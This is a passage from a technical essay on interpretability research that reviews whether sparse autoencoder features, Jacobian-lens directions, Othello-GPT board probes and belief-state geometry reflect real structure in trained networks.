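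Neither version of the loss measures how later layers use the activations, so a dictionary can summarize them very well without matching the parts those layers use.

### Two dictionaries for the same points

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and its inputs produce eight points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, like the points of a compass. One dictionary contains the directions north, east, south and west. Another contains the four directions halfway between them. The table shows how each dictionary rebuilds four of the points, and the other four follow the same pattern.

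| Point | Dictionary of N, E, S and W | Dictionary of NE, SE, SW and NW |
|---|---|---|
| N | N at 1 | NW at 0.71, NE at 0.71 |
| NE | N at 0.71, E at 0.71 | NE at 1 |
| E | E at 1 | NE at 0.71, SE at 0.71 |
| SE | E at 0.71, S at 0.71 | SE at 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all eight points exactly, with an average of 1.5 latents per point and a total activity of about 9.66. The loss is therefore the same, and only the random starting weights could determine which one the autoencoder learns. If the autoencoder had room for eight latents, it could give each point its own direction and reduce the total activity to 8. North-east would then be a separate feature, unconnected to north and east.

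More informative data would break the tie. If most points lay exactly north, east, south or west, the first dictionary would have the lower loss. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved in 2006 that data can determine a dictionary except for the order and scale of its items. They assumed that every data point is an exact combination of the same small number of items, k; that among any 2k items, none can be built from the others; and that the data include enough varied examples of every combination of k items. In a plane, any two different directions are enough to build a third, so the theorem applies only if every point uses a single item, and half of the compass points use two.

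It is hard to know whether a language model's activations meet these conditions. With 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, there are about 5 × 10^51 combinations, although later theorems relax the requirement to have examples of every one. No amount of data can separate two features that always occur together in the same proportions. Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained, so the activations may not be exact sums of a few features.

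Training can also fail to find a dictionary that the data determine. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, a closely related type that applies its limit to a whole batch of examples instead of to each one, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, but accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. TopK's success suggests that the data did determine the dictionary and the other autoencoders failed to find it. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and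 the other three types only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common features. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

### Text, method and training

A latent that responds to percent signs might reflect the text, because a percent sign is a distinct token and almost any network will give it distinctive activations. It might reflect the method, which always returns a full dictionary and is biased toward directions that are rarely active. Or it might reflect something the model has learned to compute, such as that the number before the sign is a proportion. All three explanations can be partly true, but they imply different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

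| What the latent reflects | Model given random weights | Autoencoder retrained from a new seed | Latent altered in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Similar latents appear | The latent usually reappears | There may be no specific effect |
| The method | Latents of similar quality appear | A different latent may take its place | There may be no specific effect |
| The trained computation | The latent disappears | The latent reappears if the search is thorough | The effect fits the label |

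### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and randomised the rest in the same way. They also used the models as they were before training. As a case where the method ought to fail, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

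Each latent's score came from another language model, which described the latent from passages that activated it. Using only that description, the model then judged whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models, where the latents of the randomised versions scored lower.

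These results may arise because a random network can pass on the sparse structure of text, which an autoencoder can then find. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list with few non-zero entries and each column of D is the direction for one entry. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few entries are active, but in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks produced fairly sparse-looking outputs even from unstructured noise, so the architecture may contribute some structure too. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

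They did find one difference between the trained and randomised models. For each latent, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way, so most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. This suggests that training adds latents for more abstract properties, which the usual scores don't distinguish from simple ones. But the noise control also had a high spread, so a wide spread is evidence of something learned only if the latent also has a good description.

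Two earlier comparisons had favoured trained models more clearly. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that scores for descriptions distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the input, so a random network has less existing structure to pass on. On this explanation, a random model is a demanding control for language because so many concepts have their own words.

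### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximise overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

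Even when two autoencoders have few latents in common, the ones they don't share may be real features. If a model has more features than an autoencoder has latents, each autoencoder might find a different selection of them. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a given one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing each time, only about 1 per cent would have remained unmatched. So some latents seem to appear reliably across training runs, while a large group appears very rarely. Some of the rare ones could still be real features that are hard to find.

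Latents that appeared with more seeds had better descriptions on average, but many with no counterpart also had descriptions that scored well, so interpretability doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent matched with it in the other autoencoder responded to word fragments, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

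The amount of overlap also depends on the method. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders that used the penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders that used this penalty had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared. That result is good evidence that dictionaries are not entirely arbitrary. But a method can give consistent results because it has a consistent bias, and TopK autoencoders, which overlapped less, recovered the known features best in the artificial test.

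Paulo and Belrose's main comparisons all used trained models. Without the same test on randomised models, the comparisons can't show whether the shared latents come from training or from the text. One shared latent responded to percent symbols, and its descriptions scored 0.95 and 0.97 in the two autoencoders. Heap and colleagues found this sort of single-token latent in random networks.

### Different dictionary sizes

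Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a unique and complete set of features that don't divide any further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call these features canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They tested for them using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

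They first added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction supplied information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder's errors were especially large where that phrase occurred. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, which fits the view that features exist to be found and that a larger dictionary finds more of them.

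Their other result is harder to reconcile with that view. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents would represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine could use a single "blue square" latent. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, one latent with a value of about 1.41 would replace two with a value of 1 each, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Training would therefore favour the nine combined latents even if every later layer used colour and shape separately, and any division into "blue square", "red circle" and so on would then come from the method.

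To look for combined latents in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Many of the components also resembled latents in smaller autoencoders.

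However, these decompositions accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model must also somehow retrieve facts about Einstein to state them, and a unit for Einstein could help with this even if its direction is partly a sum of more general ones. Whether Einstein functions as a unit in the model depends on how later layers use the direction, which neither autoencoder's loss measures.

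Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model uses. A realist can accept Leask and colleagues' advice without accepting Paulo and Belrose's conclusion, since the counter modulo 6 also had more than one correct division. But the counter's transitions determined which divisions were correct, and an autoencoder needs a comparable test that is independent of its training loss.

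### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but randomised parts of the autoencoder. On layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had random directions that stayed fixed during training. The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

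The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma's twelfth layer, with about 160 latents active per token. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent identifies a property such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from changing one fact about a subject while trying to preserve others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

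| Autoencoder | Share of variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted autoencoders match the trained ones and that current measures can't confirm that features are meaningful. But their summary uses the best restricted autoencoder for each measure, and no single one matches the trained version on every measure. Across the layers and types they compared, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

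The autoencoder that scored highest on editing was also less random than its description suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. The rule lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to raise the similarity to 0.6. Fixed random directions are a stricter control, and they did much worse at editing. The editing score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so a method that changed nothing would score 0.5. By that standard, fixed random directions achieved little and the trained ones achieved a good deal. (In Gemma's nineteenth layer, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test had nothing to distinguish there.)

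The criticism of probing holds up better. Among more than 73,000 latents, one will often correlate with sentiment by chance, and the small advantage of trained directions over fixed random ones in this layer wasn't statistically significant. Descriptions of the directions kept near their starting points scored 0.88, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones. These results show that good scores for probing and description can come from the size of the dictionary and the flexibility of the encoder. They don't show that the underlying model lacks features, because that model was trained in every case.

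*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks such measures on artificial data with 16,384 known features before applying them to a model. It uses 35 autoencoders of five types, versions with random weights or shuffled directions, and a perfect dictionary made from 4,096 of the true features. A measure that doesn't rank the perfect dictionary above the shuffled one is of little use on a language model, where no perfect dictionary is available for comparison.

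### Features that recur in different models

If autoencoders find the same feature in two models with different weights, one autoencoder's starting point can't explain the match. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that autoencoders found mostly similar features in different small transformers, and that these features resembled each other more than they resembled their own model's neurons. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues matched autoencoder latents between different language models by how closely their activity correlated on the same text. The relations among the matched latents were more similar across models than random pairing would produce.

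Chance pairing is a useful control, but it doesn't exclude the text as the source of the matches. Two random networks that read the same sentences will both give percent signs distinctive activations, and autoencoders trained on them may well find matching latents. Recurrence would be stronger evidence of a trained computation if researchers ran the same comparison on randomised models and counted only the matches that disappeared there. The later layers are the natural place to look, because Heap and colleagues found that latents there respond to a wider range of tokens in trained models.

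### Swaps with predicted answers

Recurrence does not show what a model uses a feature for. Interventions can, particularly if the label predicts a specific new answer. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported interventions of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. They used directions from the model's own weights instead of training a dictionary. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

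J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns the final layer's activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" shows which activations tend to make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the *Jacobian lens*. Each direction's label is fixed before anyone looks at which texts activate it, and the method has no sparsity penalty that would favour combinations such as "blue square".

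One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The experimenters measured the activations along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

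The same swap also worked for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept had been weak in the lens before the swap.

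Nobody trained these directions to make the model answer 6, whereas the map for the supposed carry variable was trained on the answers it was meant to produce. The "spider" direction might still have partly encoded "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers computed the number of legs from the animal.

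They also tested whether any large change would have the same effect. For 90 prompts, they represented the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. They then split each representation into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder produced that answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when they prevented the swap from changing the concept's lens values. In a separate experiment, removing the ten most active lens directions made the models describe experiences in flatter language, while other disturbances of the same size left the descriptions close to normal.

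An untrained model can't serve as a control for the spider swap in the usual way, because it has no information about how many legs a spider or an ant has. The lens would still produce a ranked list of words from the untrained model's activations, since it scores every token whatever the weights are. A plausible list of words is therefore weaker evidence than a successful swap. The swaps are good evidence of trained computation, because neither the prompt nor the definition of the lens supplies the number 6.

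The swaps support only a limited set of features, however. The method works only for concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise. At most about 25 lens directions seem to be active at once, based on the point at which adding another improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. These account for less than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explain. There are also more lens directions than dimensions, so the same activations can be broken down into them in more than one way, and Gurnee and colleagues call their limit on the number of active directions somewhat arbitrary. Only a small fraction of the latents in a sparse autoencoder lined up with the lens directions. Many of the others dealt with syntax and bookkeeping, and the swaps don't test those.

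A correct label can also mislead about what the model uses in a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to name the language, name a famous author in it, continue the passage or spot a change of language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence, so for those tasks it must have relied on something the swap didn't change.

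## Whether learned states follow the structure of the task

Anyone can work out the states of a board game, a street map or an arithmetic problem, and the moves between them. Researchers can therefore check whether a network trained on such a task represents histories the same way when they lead to the same state of the task's smallest automaton, and differently when they don't. They can also check whether the network moves from state to state as the task does. They can't check features this way when a model continues a passage in Spanish, because nobody can say in advance which internal steps it should take.

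Any network that never makes a mistake will pass this check on its outputs. The check is therefore most useful when the network makes occasional mistakes, which can show how it groups histories, or when researchers examine how its activations are arranged, which the task doesn't determine.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the square of each move, so a reader must work out the colours to know which moves are legal next.

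In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move sequences of 20 million random legal Othello games, without showing it a board or any rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy on games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

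They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, only slightly better than their 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, but stayed above 25 per cent on the random network, so they couldn't compute the colours just from the information about the moves that a random network passes on. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

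That conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then recovered the board state from the same network with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent using colour labels.

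A linear probe may fail to find a disc's colour even in a network that represents both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can separate black discs from white ones. Colour and m are related in the same way as B and Q in the two-switch counter, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can recover either from the other.

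The difference in accuracy must come from the network, because the two codings carry the same information and the probes were equally simple. A sceptic could still call this relabelling, since the researchers tried the second coding only after the board didn't look linear under the first. But "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better. If every disc changed colour and the other player were to move, the legal continuations would be the same, so the smallest automaton for the game doesn't need to record colour.

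Interventions support this reading. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 with a more complicated edit, and 0.06 on a set of boards that no legal game could produce. Both teams trained their probes on board positions, not on the network's predicted moves, which avoids the weakness of the carry map for addition. Geiger and colleagues discuss the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The edits bear on this condition because, after an edit, Othello-GPT predicts moves that would be legal on a board other than the one in the transcript.

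The network might still store colours as well, and its later layers might rely on those. An experimenter could test this by reversing, at a middle layer, only the network's signal for whose turn it is. The predicted moves should stay the same if later layers work from "mine" and "yours", but switch to the other player's legal moves if they work from colour and turn.

A network can represent the board correctly without updating it one move at a time, as the automaton does. A game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game in order. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped, and attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, but they didn't fully explain how the network computes the board. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one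 where probes read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's representation of the board still works late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side.

Later work has mostly strengthened the evidence that these networks represent the board internally. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves, a description that fits the first half of a game better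 than the second.

### Scoring networks against the smallest automaton

A probe can find the board position in a network's activations even if the network treats two routes to the same position differently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this directly by comparing a model's continuations of sequences that lead to the same state.

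They first explain that legal next moves don't show that a model has learned the game. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a model that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are hardly ever full. Two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a sequence is legal on one and illegal on the other.

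Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history, meaning that the model gives every token a probability above 1 per cent. The pair passes only if the model also accepts all 30 after the other history. Their *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

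The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state at any point is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random delays added to the streets, and a third from random walks. The last column of the table shows how often each model still produced a valid route when the experimenters replaced 10 per cent of its turns with random legal ones.

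| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could usually recover their current location, but their predictions about which continuations were possible from the same place were often inconsistent. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added errors to true routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just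 random.

The compression scores may overstate the models' errors, because one mismatch in 30 continuations is enough to fail a pair. If each continuation had a 2.3 per cent chance of a mismatch, about half of all pairs would fail, as they did for the random-walk model. Training on shortest routes also does little to push the probability of a legal but roundabout turn above 1 per cent, so the low recall of models trained this way partly reflects a narrower task than the one in the test. This narrowness is still a weakness, since replacing even 1 per cent of turns with detours reduced valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent for the model trained on shortest routes.

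Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The one trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on every measure, which agrees with the evidence from probes and edits. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, although non-linear probes had recovered the board from its activations with an error rate of only 9.4 per cent. It may have treated different routes to the same board differently because the order of a strong player's moves could be a clue to what that player will do next.

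These scores depend only on a network's outputs, so renaming or redividing its internal states can't change them, and a high score doesn't show how the network is organised. To test whether the network merges histories internally, an experimenter could swap the activations of two histories that reach the same intersection with the same destination. If the network treats them as one state, its later predictions shouldn't change. A sceptic could also object that the researchers chose the automaton. Comparing it with rival automata would address this objection. For example, a model trained on shortest routes might fit an automaton for shortest routes much better than one for legal streets.

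### What a network carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn new labels for the states of a task. They assigned each state 0 or 1 at random, trained the network further on a few labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other inputs. They repeated this with new random labels. A network that organises its inputs by state should usually make the same prediction for two histories that end in the same state, whichever labels it was trained on.

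In their simplest task, a walker moves along a line with five positions, starting at position 1. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that learns a label for one sequence should apply it to the other. Scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. An LSTM scored 0.78 for treating sequences that end in the same state alike and 0.92 for separating those that end in different states, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Both networks had always chosen legal moves in the original task.

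The results for Othello were worse. The transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, about the same as the 0.71 of an untrained transformer, and 0.62 for separating different boards, below the untrained transformer's 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. This grouping is coarser than the smallest automaton's, because two boards can allow the same next moves but different moves later. The game's transitions therefore don't preserve the grouping.

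These results seem to conflict with the nearly perfect linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT, but two explanations could reconcile them. These networks may have tracked the board less well, since by one of the paper's measures their top predictions were legal only about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for Othello-GPT. A network could also represent the complete board but learn new labels from other information that is easier to use in further training. A failure to reuse a state is therefore weaker evidence against its existence than a failed intervention would be.

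In another experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended on only one mass and left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time. The comparison may be a little unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit and the transformer may not have been able to work it out from positions, but this doesn't explain why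 one formula left out distance.

The test depends only on whether two inputs share a state, so it gives the same result whether a researcher describes an Othello board by colour or by "mine" and "yours". Vafa and colleagues count this as an advantage over probes. The test can't show which coding a network uses, but a network also can't pass because of a lucky choice of coding. Further training might create the grouping instead of revealing it. Freezing the network and training only a small readout would address this, but researchers would again have to decide how powerful the readout should be.

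### The geometry of an ideal predictor's beliefs

An Othello transcript determines the board completely, but many sequences leave the state of the process that produced them uncertain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hidden machine that cycles through three states. It emits 0 in state S0, 1 in S1, and 0 or 1 at random in SR, then starts again. An observer who sees the tokens but not the states can only assign a probability to each state, and those three probabilities are the observer's *belief*.

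Before any token, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It can't have come from S0, but it could have come from S1, with probability 1/3, or from SR, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first case is twice as likely and would leave the machine in SR, while the second would leave it in S0. The new belief is therefore 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0.

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 0 |
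|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1" the next token is equally uncertain, but the observer must distinguish the two cases because a next token of 0 is certain to be followed by 1 in the first case and by 0 in the second.

In general, if η is the row of probabilities and T(x) is the table of chances that the machine emits x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

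η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The belief after "1, 0" lies halfway between the corners for S0 and S1. This position is more than a choice of labels, because the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains. Every such probability after "1, 0" is therefore the average of its values at the two corners. Many different hidden machines can produce the same sequences, but Shai and colleagues argue that the probabilities of all possible futures determine one geometry, which corresponds to the smallest such machine. A linear change of coordinates can stretch or tilt the triangle, but the belief after "1, 0" stays halfway between the same two corners.

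Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden processes of this type and looked for a linear map from activations to beliefs. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and a plane in the space of the network's 64 activations reproduced it closely. The fit improved during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every point to the centre.

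Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 when they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the beliefs read from the network closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

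A network could predict this process perfectly without arranging its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that does this, which Rick Goldstein built by setting the weights by hand. Any perfect predictor has to separate the 36 beliefs somewhere, but their linear arrangement is a further result of training. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in both recurrent networks and transformers.

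*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two interacting agents. If one has three hidden states and the other has four, a joint belief takes 12 numbers, one for each pair of states. The paper proves that if the two beliefs start out independent, they can be updated separately, so seven numbers are enough. The seven numbers hold the same information as the 12, but each of the 12 is a product of two of the seven. A linear probe can't multiply its inputs, so it can distinguish a network that stores only the separate beliefs from one that stores the joint belief. The paper reports that trained transformers represent the two beliefs separately and linearly.

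Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief geometry in ordinary language models. They prompted six open models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed. The models' predictions usually improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes at the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

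A high R² might arise simply because recent letters largely determine the belief and any transformer's activations carry information about recent letters. Balcells and colleagues tested this with sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before. Activations from those sequences also gave surprisingly high scores in three of the four families of processes, although activations from the real processes usually did better. In two families, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities could. This comparison isn't possible for Mess3, because its beliefs and next-letter probabilities can be converted into each other linearly.

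They also replaced the activations at the last ten letters with ones that encoded a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. When they inserted random beliefs as a control, the predictions didn't move towards the same target. A more demanding test would have checked whether each random belief produced the prediction it implied.

A sceptic can still say that the edits work only because a belief includes the next-token probabilities. Balcells and colleagues found that changing a belief while keeping those probabilities fixed affected later layers, but they leave open whether it affects predictions further ahead. The three-state machine allows a direct test. An experimenter could replace the belief after "0, 1" with the belief after "1, 0", which leaves the next prediction at 1/2. If the next token is then 0, the model should predict 1 instead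 of 0 for the token after it.

### Addition on a circle

Small networks trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder, for example after division by 113, often place the numbers on circles. At *frequency* k, the number a sits k × a/113 of a full turn around the circle, so at frequency 5 the number 10 is 50/113 of the way round.

These circles can't be component machines like the two-state and three-state counters inside the counter modulo 6, because 113 is prime and so adding 1 preserves no non-trivial division of the 113 states. The position on any one circle is also enough to identify the number, at least with exact arithmetic, so the other circles repeat the same information.

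They are still structure in another sense. On each circle, adding b turns every point through the same angle. There are about 2 × 10^184 ways to place 113 numbers on 113 evenly spaced points, and only 12,656 of them make adding 1 turn every point through the same angle. An observer could use any of the others as labels, but addition would then turn different points through different angles. The frequency of a single circle is partly a matter of labelling, since renumbering the inputs can change frequency 5 to frequency 15. But the same renumbering would change frequency 10 to frequency 30, so the ratio between the two frequencies would stay the same.

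Networks need several circles because neighbouring points are hard to tell apart. Suppose a network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998 at frequency 1, almost as high as the correct answer's 1, but only 0.01 at frequency 28.

Researchers disagree about how these networks combine two numbers. Let w be 2πk/113. In the *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, the network multiplies its inputs to get

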